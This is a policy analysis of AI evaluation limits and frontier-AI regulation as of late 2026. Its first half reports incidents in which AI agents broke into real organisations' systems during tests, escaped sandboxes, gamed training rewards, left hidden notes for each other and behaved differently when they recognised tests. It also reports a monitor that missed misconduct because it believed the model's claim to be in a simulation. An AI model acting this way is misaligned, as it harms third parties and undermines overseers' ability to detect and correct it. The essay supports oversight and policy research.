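*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) concludes that evaluations set a lower bound on a model's capability but no upper bound. A model that completes a task in a test can do that task, but a model that fails may either lack the ability or have an ability the testers didn't find a way to bring out. In one of the paper's examples, testers found that GPT-4 Turbo could exploit only 5% of the software flaws of a certain type. Another team gave the same model better tools, and it exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it could try again.

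How much this matters depends on the danger. To assess misuse, testers only need to find what an attacker would find, and they have some advantages, such as being able to use a version without safety training or train a model specifically to bring out a dangerous skill. Barnett and Thiergart, who wrote the paper at MIRI, accepted that such testing could work in principle if nobody steals the model, but they thought the tests of the time fell well short.

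They are more pessimistic about a misaligned model that acts on its own. It might use abilities the testers never discovered, or deliberately do badly in the test. Extra training can counter this when people have examples of the skill, but there are no examples of attacks that haven't been invented yet. Testers can also find problems by staging an opportunity for a model to misbehave, but if the model doesn't take it, they learn little about what it would do elsewhere.

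Many company policies assume that a weaker ability will appear before the dangerous one and serve as a warning. Barnett and Thiergart point out that both could appear at once. Even a test done without delay might come too late, because a dangerous model could do harm during training or internal use, before the final evaluation.

Their argument is stronger as logic than as a guide to policy, because regulators rarely need proof that an ability is absent. If skilled testers spend months trying to bring it out and fail, that is real evidence. The argument is most persuasive about conduct in settings that nobody has tested. Anthropic's worst incidents of 2026 happened in a setting it had never tested, a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution.

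### What testing has achieved

Experts at the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) look for a "universal jailbreak", a general way around a model's safety rules. The time they needed to find one rose roughly 40-fold between model generations, from minutes to several hours, according to the UK government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But they still found some way past the safeguards of every system they tested. The research behind AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* covered more than 30 systems.

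A 40-fold increase would turn a ten-minute jailbreak into one that takes nearly seven hours. That would deter most casual users, but a determined group can spend a day on it, and anyone who succeeds can share the method. The extra time helps most if the developer watches for repeated attempts and blocks the accounts making them.

Developers have also caught problems during training. In February 2026 Anthropic noticed that Claude Mythos Preview was gaming its training rewards, and discarded three days of training, much as Bowman's "bumpers" plan recommends. In April the company paused other changes to its training tasks for about a month while it overhauled them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that the company found problems in more than 10% of the tasks, including some that a model could pass by cheating.

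The clearest improvement is in recent Claude models. When Anthropic tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of scenarios. Mythos 5.2, released in November, did so in 3.1%, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*. Such a large fall is unlikely to be chance, but it is harder to tell whether the model would behave as well outside a test.

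### What testing missed

After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in July, Anthropic searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found three incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations' systems (Anthropic, *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). Anthropic was able to reach two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed. In August, it found a fourth incident in a set of transcripts that the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious.

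On July 28, AISI noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* (Muncaster, 2026) reports that agents had acted against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 test runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of the 19 actions, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, but it had no monitoring designed to watch the tests as they ran.

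In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described less serious cases. Claude had submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on other sites, some run by US government agencies. Anthropic considered the impact minimal. Fortune reported that in one case, Claude had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders. The police marked the tip as spam but called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

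| What happened | When it began | When the organisation recognised it | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| An early Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems | January | August | 7 months |
| Other Claude models broke into three organisations' systems | April, for the earliest | July 24 | 3 months |
| OpenAI's agents left notes for one another before the Hugging Face attack | May | July 19, when a broader investigation began | 2 months |
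| Claude sent a false tip to the police | July | September | 2 months |

OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI had all left similar gaps in their oversight of evaluations. OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on internal use of its models and on its main training runs, which it considered riskiest. Anthropic had tightened security across the company in the spring but overlooked evaluations, "and third-party evaluations above all". People had treated tests as a safe way to find out what a model could do, even though testers ran models without their usual safeguards and told them, thousands of times, to attack something.

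Anthropic's first account of its incidents was also too generous. In July it described them as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, largely because the models had written that they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew its strong claims about what the models had believed. It had also rerun the newer model that stopped its attack, starting from points in the original transcript. In most reruns the model continued the attack, so its decision to stop the first time may have been luck.

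### Evaluation awareness

Researchers call a model's ability to recognise a test "evaluation awareness". UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one pre-release UK government test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation in 96% of cases.

A model can notice a test without changing its behaviour, so Anthropic used interpretability tools to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a substantive choice. It found signs of this in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) complains that the company barely estimated how much, or in which direction, this awareness changed the model's behaviour.

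That omission matters a lot. Suppose a model suspects a test in 96% of runs and misbehaves in 3% of all runs, but never suspects one in real use.

- If suspicion makes no difference, it will misbehave in about 3% of real cases.
- If it misbehaves only when it suspects nothing, all the misconduct falls in the other 4% of runs, and the rate in real use will be 75%.
- If it misbehaves only when it suspects a test, it will not misbehave in real use at all.

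In the 2026 incidents, models seemed more likely to do harm when they had concluded that nothing around them was real. The more common worry is that a model will behave well because someone is watching. In Anthropic's simulation of its worst incident, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 33% for Mythos 5.1. Mythos 5.1 did so only after correctly stating that the situation was simulated, so a test like this could exaggerate the danger.

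But Mythos 5's stated belief that it was in a simulation is a poor excuse. When Anthropic edited the original transcript to make a simulation less plausible, the model still attacked, and it stopped only when the evidence that the situation was real was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that it often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The paper reports similar results for other companies' models. It recommends that testers treat bad conduct as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. That seems sensible, since an agent that dismisses inconvenient evidence that its situation is real would be dangerous in ordinary work too.

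XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why newer models do better. The newer models may be better trained, or they may recognise the test more often. Anthropic has some evidence for the first explanation, because adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning in a separate test. Both explanations could be partly true.

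### Do the conditions for learning from failure hold?

A general-purpose agent has no fixed set of uses, and in these tests agents went beyond even the limited task they had been given. Testers can set some limits. Anthropic now asks outside testers to state which targets and actions are in scope and to check beforehand that the task has a solution, because agents given an impossible task tend to look for other ways to complete it. However, nobody can check every task that customers set.

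Outsiders see much less of these failures than of a plane crash. Developers keep transcripts of what a model did, but they decide who may read them. OpenAI let three researchers from METR, an independent evaluation organisation, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, investigate the Hugging Face attack over six days. They published a 91-page report, and Platformer notes that OpenAI was not required to make so much public. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the restrictions on the investigators and wanted them to have the access and editorial independence of the US agency that investigates air crashes. METR's agreement with Anthropic is more generous, since it initially runs for eight weeks and lets employees share confidential information.

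The harm has been limited so far. Anthropic's most serious case exposed several hundred rows from a company's database, and UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) found no real-world harm from AISI's incident. The harm was limited partly because Anthropic's models used basic techniques and kept to the narrow task of winning the exercise. A more capable model that behaved as recklessly could do far more damage, and a run of minor incidents does little to reassure people who fear an irreversible first failure.

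Developers have had time to correct faults, but much of it has passed before they noticed them. Delays of two to seven months are long in this industry. Anthropic had tested Mythos 5.1 by early September and released Mythos 5.2 in November, so a fault could go undetected until a newer model had replaced the faulty one.

Evidence about one model also transfers poorly to the next. In Anthropic's simulation, Claude Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in 22% of runs, Opus 4.8 in 39%, and Mythos 5 in 82%. Anyone relying on the earlier results would have badly underestimated the rate for Mythos 5. Anthropic searched its training data but could not find a single cause. Biased reasoning had mostly declined across its models before the company began to track it closely, but a developer that doesn't know why a fault declined can't be sure it won't return.

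### Pauses and safety cases

OpenAI stopped some of its research immediately after the Hugging Face attack. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published in August 2026, announced that the company had paused reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success, for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release. The company kept its largest planned run on hold and extended monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which its stronger models used tools. It estimated that monitoring added about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered, which is more than a company would need to spend just to look careful.

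The August measures were not enough. On September 20 OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models after a research model gained limited access to the internet. The company promised to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). It also held back GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent at its tasks and "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety. The pause ended on October 1.

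During that pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move assurance to an earlier stage, which Barnett and Thiergart's argument suggests is necessary. A frontier model can do harm during training, unlike an infusion pump that is still being designed. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and concedes that making them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power will be hard, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

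By November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and cut frontier training off from the live internet. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* also describes a central system that can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order, but the order itself could take about an hour. Under the August rules, OpenAI aimed to issue an alert within 30 minutes of detecting something worrying, and staff then had up to 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before pausing the work. An hour would still be a huge improvement on two months, provided that the monitors detect the problem.

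Anthropic's largest pause came without a new incident. On November 30, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research continues. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days. If they are right, the delay does little to slow AI down, and its value depends on which weaknesses Anthropic's staff fix before they train a stronger model.

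### Is correction keeping up?

On the optimistic reading, this shows incremental assurance working. OpenAI disclosed an embarrassing failure, which led Anthropic to look for similar ones and publish what it found. Both companies then changed how they train, test and monitor models. Later models behaved better in tests, and nobody suffered serious harm. When Anthropic replays its incidents, its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour. Andrew Freedman, who runs an AI safety non-profit, called OpenAI's pause a legitimate effort to avoid releasing misaligned models, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

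On a pessimistic reading, developers had plenty of warnings and acted on them late. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that in May, before any of these incidents became public, METR had already documented 44 cases of agents deliberately acting against their users' intentions. Some of those agents had escaped sandboxes or tried to hide what they had done. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, one of the outside investigators called the attack "a major warning shot" that "might be the last one we get".

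Monitoring is also getting harder. In May AISI researchers warned in *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues) that people might lose some of their ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that by December several of the properties this oversight depends on were weakening, some faster than AISI had expected. Recent models are better at controlling what their written reasoning shows and at leaving weakly protected test environments without setting off an alarm. One of Anthropic's after-the-fact monitors would probably have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor accepted the model's claim to be in a simulation.

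There is good evidence that developers have reduced known faults and can detect repeats of known incidents, but much less that they can find a new kind of fault before it causes trouble. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits "did not warn us" of misconduct this severe, and expects other gaps remain in its tests. The pessimistic reading therefore seems more accurate for the most capable agents, though one summer of incidents, nearly all from hacking tests, is a narrow basis for judging the whole technology.

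### What would favour each reading

| Observation | Correction is keeping up | Warnings are outrunning it |
|---|---|---|
| Discovery of the next serious incident | The developer's monitors detect it within an hour | It takes months, or the victim finds it first |
| Conduct when a model cannot recognise a test | About as good as in recognised tests | Clearly worse |
| Known faults | They stay rare in later models | They return in a new generation |
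| Staged misconduct planted to test the monitors | Monitors catch a steady or rising share | The share falls as models improve |
| The end of a pause | The company shows that it met a condition it had set beforehand | It resumes without explaining what changed |

A fall in reported incidents could mean that models behave better or that people catch fewer of their failures. Two teams could help settle which by searching the same transcripts separately. Suppose one team finds 20 incidents, the other finds 25, and 10 appear on both lists. The second team has found half of the first team's incidents, so it has probably found about half of all incidents, which suggests a total of 50. Together the teams have found 35, so about 15 remain undiscovered. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many fish are in a lake.

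The estimate would be too low if both teams tended to notice the same obvious cases, as they might if both searched with the same AI model. METR could reduce this problem by examining Anthropic's transcripts with different tools from the company's own. If METR found only incidents that Anthropic already knew about, that would be good evidence for the optimistic reading. If it found many new ones, the reported incidents would have been a poor guide to how often models misbehave.

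## What laws and bills now require

No frontier AI law in the US or the EU requires developers to wait for a safety breakthrough, and the US laws don't require a safety case either. Developers mainly have to write a plan for handling the most serious risks, follow it and report certain failures. Most of the bills and official proposals of 2026 would go further by giving someone other than the developer the job of checking the plan, setting the standard or halting a release.

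### California and the states that followed it

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect in January 2026. As enacted, it covers developers who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its strictest requirements apply to those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. They must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new frontier model. A developer that violates its own framework can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

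SB 53 requires a developer to state at what point a model's abilities would become dangerous, but lets the developer choose that point. No official approves the developer's framework in advance or has the power under SB 53 to stop a release. A company could therefore comply by publishing a weak framework and following it.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later rules, much like the process regulation that Casper and colleagues recommend. The state trusts companies to design their own precautions and gives public bodies ways to verify what they report. Ziosi and colleagues call the law a first step and want California to build up outside evaluation and make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic,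 and Dean Ball, who advised on it, has joined OpenAI.

The worry about incident reports is justified. As enacted, SB 53 makes loss of control of a model reportable only if it causes death or bodily injury. The attack on Hugging Face injured nobody, so that clause would not have covered it. OpenAI might still have had to report the attack under a separate clause on models that deceive their developer. But that clause excludes tests designed to bring out such deception, and it applies only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

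New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks. New York's legislature first passed a stricter version, which would have barred developers from releasing a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The governor negotiated amendments that removed this ban and brought the law close to California's. It takes effect in January 2027. California's governor had vetoed a bill with a similar ban in 2024. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that, across the states, the toughest bills failed and modest ones that mirror industry practice became law. Even the failed bills required only that the risk be reasonable, which a developer could try to show with ordinary evidence.

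### The European Union

The EU's AI Act has stricter rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". By default, these include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers must red-team and otherwise evaluate these models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce them until August 2026.

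Since August 2, 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents under Article 91, run its own evaluations under Article 92 and request corrective measures under Article 93 (Martino Lena, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, 2026). Those measures can include restricting, withdrawing or recalling a model, and a company that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No American law gives officials comparable power over a release, but even in the EU a developer does not need the Commission's permission to release a model.

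Developers can show that they comply by signing a voluntary Code of Practice. Signatories set their own criteria for acceptable risk. For each model, they write a report in which they justify going ahead and describe conditions that would invalidate the justification. This report is close to a safety case, and is the closest any of these laws comes to incremental assurance as Bloomfield and Rushby describe it.

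Martino Lena objects that developers still decide what counts as an adequate justification. OpenAI, for example, disclosed that the reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model had become harder to monitor, but deployed the model anyway and treated the model's alignment as the main safeguard. Bloomfield and Rushby would not let a critical safety claim rest on alignment, but the Code does not settle whether OpenAI was entitled to rely on it. Martino Lena wants the EU to publish a list of the points where developers make such judgements, so that officials can compare and challenge companies' choices. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside the companies.

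The AI Act also bans some practices outright, such as social scoring. The objection is to the practices themselves, and better safety science would not remove it, so these bans are not demands for a breakthrough.

### Congress

Congress has passed nothing comparable. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) reported in September that the administration had not published it.

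The *FRONTIER Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026), one of the more detailed bills, would require each of the largest developers to hire an independent verifier with a federal licence. The California Republican Jay Obernolte put it forward in July. According to a summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026), the verifier would judge whether the company's safeguards achieve "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", and each violation could cost up to $1 million a day. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, developers would have to report critical incidents within 72 hours, and three of the four kinds of reportable incident do not require anyone to have been harmed, which would make the definition much broader than California's. Congress's audit office would also check each year that verifiers remained independent of the developers, a sensible precaution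 because developers choose and pay their verifiers.

Senators have discussed a different approach, in which the commerce secretary could ask developers for proof that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). A company would have to prove only that it took care, not that its model is safe. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that the draft would also let the government block releases and would override state AI laws. If Congress passed it in that form, companies might face a stronger federal power but no longer have to meet the duties that California and New York have already imposed.

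AI developers have also proposed rules. On September 9, OpenAI asked Congress for common testing protocols, independent assessment, incident reports, monitoring for misalignment and mandatory "alignment-evaluation gates" before deployment (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns*). OpenAI also backed four California bills, two of which the governor had signed the day before. Stanciuc cautions that companies that ask for regulation usually want a particular kind. Anthropic reportedly gave lawmakers a draft bill that would let the government act against a model only when it posed an imminent, catastrophic risk. According to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026), critics said the draft would let companies decide how many deaths are acceptable.

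The two companies' proposals differ on who bears the burden of proof. Under an evaluation gate, the developer must produce a good result before deploying the model. Under an emergency power, the model stays in use until officials can show that it is dangerous. The emergency power favours developers much more, especially when they hold most of the evidence.

The SAFE AI Act, which two Democrats and a Republican outlined on November 19, includes elements of both approaches. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Celeste Maloy, the Republican, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before powerful systems go into wide use. The government could stop a model that posed a serious and immediate danger, and states could adopt stronger rules of their own. The sponsors have not yet introduced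 the bill and are still asking experts for comments.

Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, wants the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), rather than developers, to set AI safety standards. Government and outside testers would test models continuously, and independent auditors would check that companies comply. Systems that can improve themselves in ways that might bypass safety controls would get closer review. Cantwell's six principles, published on October 7, do not include legislative text, and an aide said the means of enforcement were still to be worked out (Roll Call, *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework*, 2026).

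*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (November 2026), an unsigned paper, proposes a hazard scale modelled on the categories for nuclear facilities and the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle pathogens. Federal agencies would have six months to publish the levels and the safeguards required at each. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Federal examiners would work inside the leading companies, as bank examiners and nuclear inspectors already do in their industries, and check the safeguards while models were still being built. Contractors that knowingly concealed serious risks in AI for high-risk military and intelligence work could be liable for the harm.

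This is an incremental approach, because safeguards would increase with the hazard and the agencies would test the scale against real incidents. Biosafety levels also prohibit some work, since a laboratory without the highest level of protection may not handle the most dangerous pathogens. The framework does not specify whether some AI models would be too hazardous for any existing safeguard. If the agencies decided that some were, the top level would be much like a demand for a safety breakthrough.

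All of these federal proposals will lapse if Congress does not pass them by early January, and their sponsors will have to introduce them again. According to Dille (2026), in *Tech policy coalition calls for new Congress to set AI safety standards*, Democrats take over the majority that month. This change may help Cantwell's ideas more than those of Republican negotiators.

### Britain and Australia

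The UK has no law specifically on frontier AI safety. AISI tests models, but only with the companies' cooperation. Anthropic, for instance, did not give AISI access to Mythos 5.1 before release.

On November 18 a cross-party committee of MPs called for legislation. Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps:

1. No definition of acceptable harms or thresholds for risk
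2. No legal right of access to models
3. No independent check on developers' safety claims
4. Too little control over training, containment and internal use
5. No "safety-proof evidence" before release
6. No mandatory incident reports
7. No power to restrict or halt deployment
8. Too few safeguards for releases that nobody can reverse
9. Inadequate liability and redress
10. Too little protection for whistleblowers

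The chapter on the fifth gap is titled "Pre-release safety evidence", though the gap itself looks like a demand for proof. The committee states that no single approach is sufficient and recommends combining five: specific regulation of known risks, a legal duty on developers to prevent harm, digital rights, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. On the first gap, it says the government, accountable to Parliament, should decide what risks society accepts.

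On December 6, the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, rejected mandatory independent testing. In a BBC interview covered by Business Quarter's *Government resists mandatory frontier AI testing* (2026), he argued that frontier development is concentrated in the US and China and that a British law could leave the country without access to foreign models. Corbett (2026), in *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*, quotes him as saying it is "not as easy" as passing a law. EconoTimes' *Reynolds Says Britain Relies on Sector-Based AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the government prefers to leave AI to each industry's regulators. That suits the prescription clinic, which already has a health regulator, but it leaves nobody clearly responsible for a model that is not yet used in any industry.

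A medium-sized market that acts alone does risk losing access. The EU adopted binding rules although it also depends heavily on American models, but companies have more to lose by leaving the EU. The committee sees the trade-off differently because it thinks people and businesses will not adopt AI widely unless they trust it. It is also gathering evidence on a global convention that Britain could promote during its G20 presidency in 2027, which would partly answer the objection to acting alone. Ministers customarily reply to a committee within two months, so a response is due in January.

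Australia's parliamentary committee on AI published its final report in November. Technology executives quoted in Dynamic Business' *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps* called the committee's recommendations a solid start, provided they lead to action.

### Does any government demand a breakthrough?

On September 23, Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled the bill that comes closest to demanding a safety breakthrough. The bill, which Congress has not passed, would permanently ban superintelligence and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence to police the industry (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). It is stricter than the conditional prohibition the Future of Life Institute wants, and it does not ask for a breakthrough, because a developer who solved alignment would still have to persuade Congress to repeal the law.

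The table compares this bill with the two main laws and the proposals that say most about who would decide.

| Law or proposal | What developers must show | When | Who verifies it | Who sets acceptable risk | Who can stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 (in force) | They follow their own published framework | Continuously, with a report at each release | State officials, mostly from company disclosures | The developer | Nobody, under this law |
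| EU AI Act (in force) | They have assessed and reduced systemic risk | Before release and afterwards | The EU's AI Office | The developer, who must give reasons | The European Commission |
| UK committee (recommendation) | Evidence of safety | Before release | Independent verifiers | The government, accountable to Parliament | The state, under new powers |
| Cantwell's principles (no bill text) | Models meet federal standards | Continuously | Government and outside testers, and auditors | NIST | Undecided |
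| November hazard-scale framework (proposal) | Safeguards match the model's hazard level | During development | Federal examiners inside the company | Federal agencies | Nobody named |
| OpenAI's request (proposal) | Models pass alignment evaluations | Before deployment | Independent assessors | Common national protocols | A failed evaluation would block it |
| Coalition letter of September 16 (request) | Models meet binding standards | Before deployment | Independent auditors | The government | Nobody named |
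| Sanders bill (not passed) | Nothing would be enough for superintelligence | Never | A new federal department | Congress, through the ban | The same department |

Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and 19 other organisations, including the Future of Life Institute, wrote to Senate leaders asking for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits and the preservation of states' right to go further. Malo Bourgon of MIRI and Daniel Kokotajlo signed as individuals. The signatories describe the most advanced systems as a "plausibly existential" risk, yet they do not ask the Senate to prohibit anything. They call their requests a minimum, so the campaigners among them have not given up on a ban. But when they lobby for a law that might pass soon, they ask for much the same things as safety engineers.

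The demand for a breakthrough therefore comes mainly from campaigns. Legislators disagree more about who should decide how much risk is acceptable. Both of the main laws now in force leave that decision to developers. None of the proposals in the table sets a numerical target comparable to aviation's for reliability.

A legislature could still demand a breakthrough by accident. In June the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, reviewed a proposed federal framework and found that its most important requirements rely on methods "that do not yet exist", including evaluations of severe risks, ways to measure loss of control and a pool of certified assessors. If developers had to pass such an evaluation before release, the rule would in effect ban releases until somebody invented the evaluation, unless officials accepted whatever tests were available.

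## What a regulator can demand when failure modes are poorly understood

A regulator can make useful demands of AI developers without knowing how their systems will fail. For example, a regulator can require developers to report accidents without predicting any of them. Other demands, such as a limit on the probability of disaster, achieve little unless somebody can check whether developers have met them. The table lists ten demands, starting with those that take the least knowledge to enforce.

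| Demand | What officials need to know | What it achieves | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure of plans and test results | Whether the company has published them | Outsiders can look for mistakes | Companies publish vague plans and cannot disclose what they never looked for |
| Incident reports | What counts as an incident | Officials hear about failures that nobody predicted | Somebody has to notice the failure, and the harm has already happened |
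| Access for outside testers | Who is competent to test | People with no stake in the product look for new kinds of failure | Testers miss rare failures and behaviour that a model hides |
| Stated assumptions | What the developer's conclusions depend on | Critics know where to attack | Developers list assumptions that nobody can check |
| Limits on the context of use | Which uses could do the most harm | Some failures do less harm, whatever causes them | Users or the AI get around the limits |
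| Staged release | How to detect harm, and how fast it could spread | Early failures hurt few people | The first failure is catastrophic, or too rare to appear early |
| Independent review | Whether the reviewers are competent and independent | Reviewers catch errors the developer overlooked | Reviewers check the paperwork instead of the system |
| Safety case | Whether a technical argument is sound | The developer has to explain why its evidence is sufficient | The developer leaves out evidence against its own system |
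| Numerical risk limit | How to estimate the risk | The government decides how much risk is acceptable | Nobody can measure the risk, so companies supply numbers they cannot support |
| Proof | A precise definition of harm and an accurate model of the world | It covers every input within the model | It omits whatever the definition or the model omits |

Limits on use and staged release are the most useful measures for a regulator who knows very little. If an AI agent's payments are capped at $500 each, no error can cost more than $500 per payment, even one that nobody foresaw. These measures are much weaker against a system that could do serious harm before its release, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face.

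### Stating the assumptions

Developers often conclude from tests that a model lacks a dangerous ability. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies ten assumptions behind such conclusions, three about existing models and seven about forecasts for future ones. One is that testers have thought of every important way the model could do harm. Another is that if a model fails a safe substitute task, such as a quiz about pathogens, it could not do the dangerous task either. The paper proposes legally requiring developers to publish their assumptions and justify them to outside experts. Development of a high-risk system would stop unless the experts thought the assumptions behind it very probably held.

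Publishing a list of the assumptions behind a safety claim would take little effort and would help critics. For example, a company that says its model cannot help anyone build a weapon would have to admit that it assumes its testers are as skilled as the likely attackers. Critics could then try to show that the testers are less skilled.

The duty to justify the listed assumptions is far more drastic than the duty to list them. Barnett and Thiergart know of no way to justify several of the assumptions for an AI that acts on its own. Although the duty looks like an ordinary documentation rule, a regulator who enforced the whole proposal today would be demanding a breakthrough, because work on high-risk autonomous systems would have to stop until somebody found a way to justify those assumptions.

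### Safety cases as a legal duty

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains how a regulator could use safety cases. The developer writes the case, an independent reviewer examines it, and a regulator or the company's board decides whether to go ahead. Reviewers treat the system as unsafe unless the developer convinces them otherwise.

A regulator could begin by collecting safety cases without the power to block a release, which would give officials practice judging them. Nuclear and rail regulators already go further and must approve a safety case before they grant a licence.

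Requiring a safety case would close a gap in laws like California's, which let a company comply by following its own safety framework, even if the framework is weak. The company would also have to explain why following the framework keeps the risk acceptable.

The main alternative to safety cases is a set of fixed rules, such as compulsory tests. Rules are cheaper to follow and easier for the public to check, but the officials who write them have to know which precautions work. Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases for frontier AI because the technology changes quickly, developers know more than officials do, and only a few wealthy companies would bear the cost. Regulators could later turn the best precautions into rules for systems of similar ability. The disadvantage of safety cases is that officials have to use their judgement, which makes it easier for them to approve a weak case or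 favour a company.

*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) describes four arguments a developer could use to show that an AI is safe. It compares the AI to a robber who might steal a diamond.

| Argument | Why the diamond is safe | What the developer claims about the AI | A difficulty in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inability | The robber is an infant | It is too weak to cause a catastrophe | Models have broken into real organisations' systems |
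| Control | The robber is in jail | Safeguards would stop it | Agents have escaped from test environments |
| Trustworthiness | The robber does not steal | It would behave well even if it could do harm | Models often recognise tests |
| Deference | The head of a security firm vouches for the diamond's safety | Credible AI advisers say it is safe | Somebody first has to show that the advisers are trustworthy |

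Clymer and colleagues expected developers to rely mostly on inability at first and to move down the list as AI improved. In March 2024 they wrote that AI systems seemed "utterly incapable" of causing unacceptable outcomes. That is now much harder to argue for cyberattacks, so developers have to rely more on control and trustworthiness, for which the methods are less mature. Clymer and colleagues rated 16 specific arguments on how soon developers could use them, how much confidence they could give and whether they would work for very powerful AI. None got full marks on all three.

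Buhl and colleagues thought developers could use existing techniques to write reasonable safety cases for the systems of 2024. They acknowledge that developers may need "significant breakthroughs" in safety research before they can write such cases for more advanced AI, but they see no reason for regulators to wait for these breakthroughs before requiring safety cases. They say a developer that cannot write an adequate case for a dangerous system should not deploy it.

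A duty to submit a safety case would partly resolve the dispute between incremental assurance and a breakthrough. A developer could meet it with ordinary evidence for a modest system, but might need new science for a very dangerous one. The legislature would not have to decide in advance which systems need new science, but it would have to trust the regulator to reject weak cases. Experts already disagree about what makes a case adequate, and Buhl and colleagues warn decision-makers not to rely on safety cases until the methods are more robust.

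### How a safety case becomes paperwork

The Nimrod disaster shows how badly the safety case process can go wrong. On 2 September 2006, fuel leaked onto a hot pipe in a British reconnaissance aircraft over Afghanistan, and the fire killed all 14 people on board. The safety case had missed the danger. Haddon-Cave (2017), in *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World*, recalls that the Ministry of Defence had paid the manufacturer several hundred thousand pounds to write it. The people who flew and maintained the aircraft played no part, and few knew it existed. Officials approved it during a PowerPoint session.

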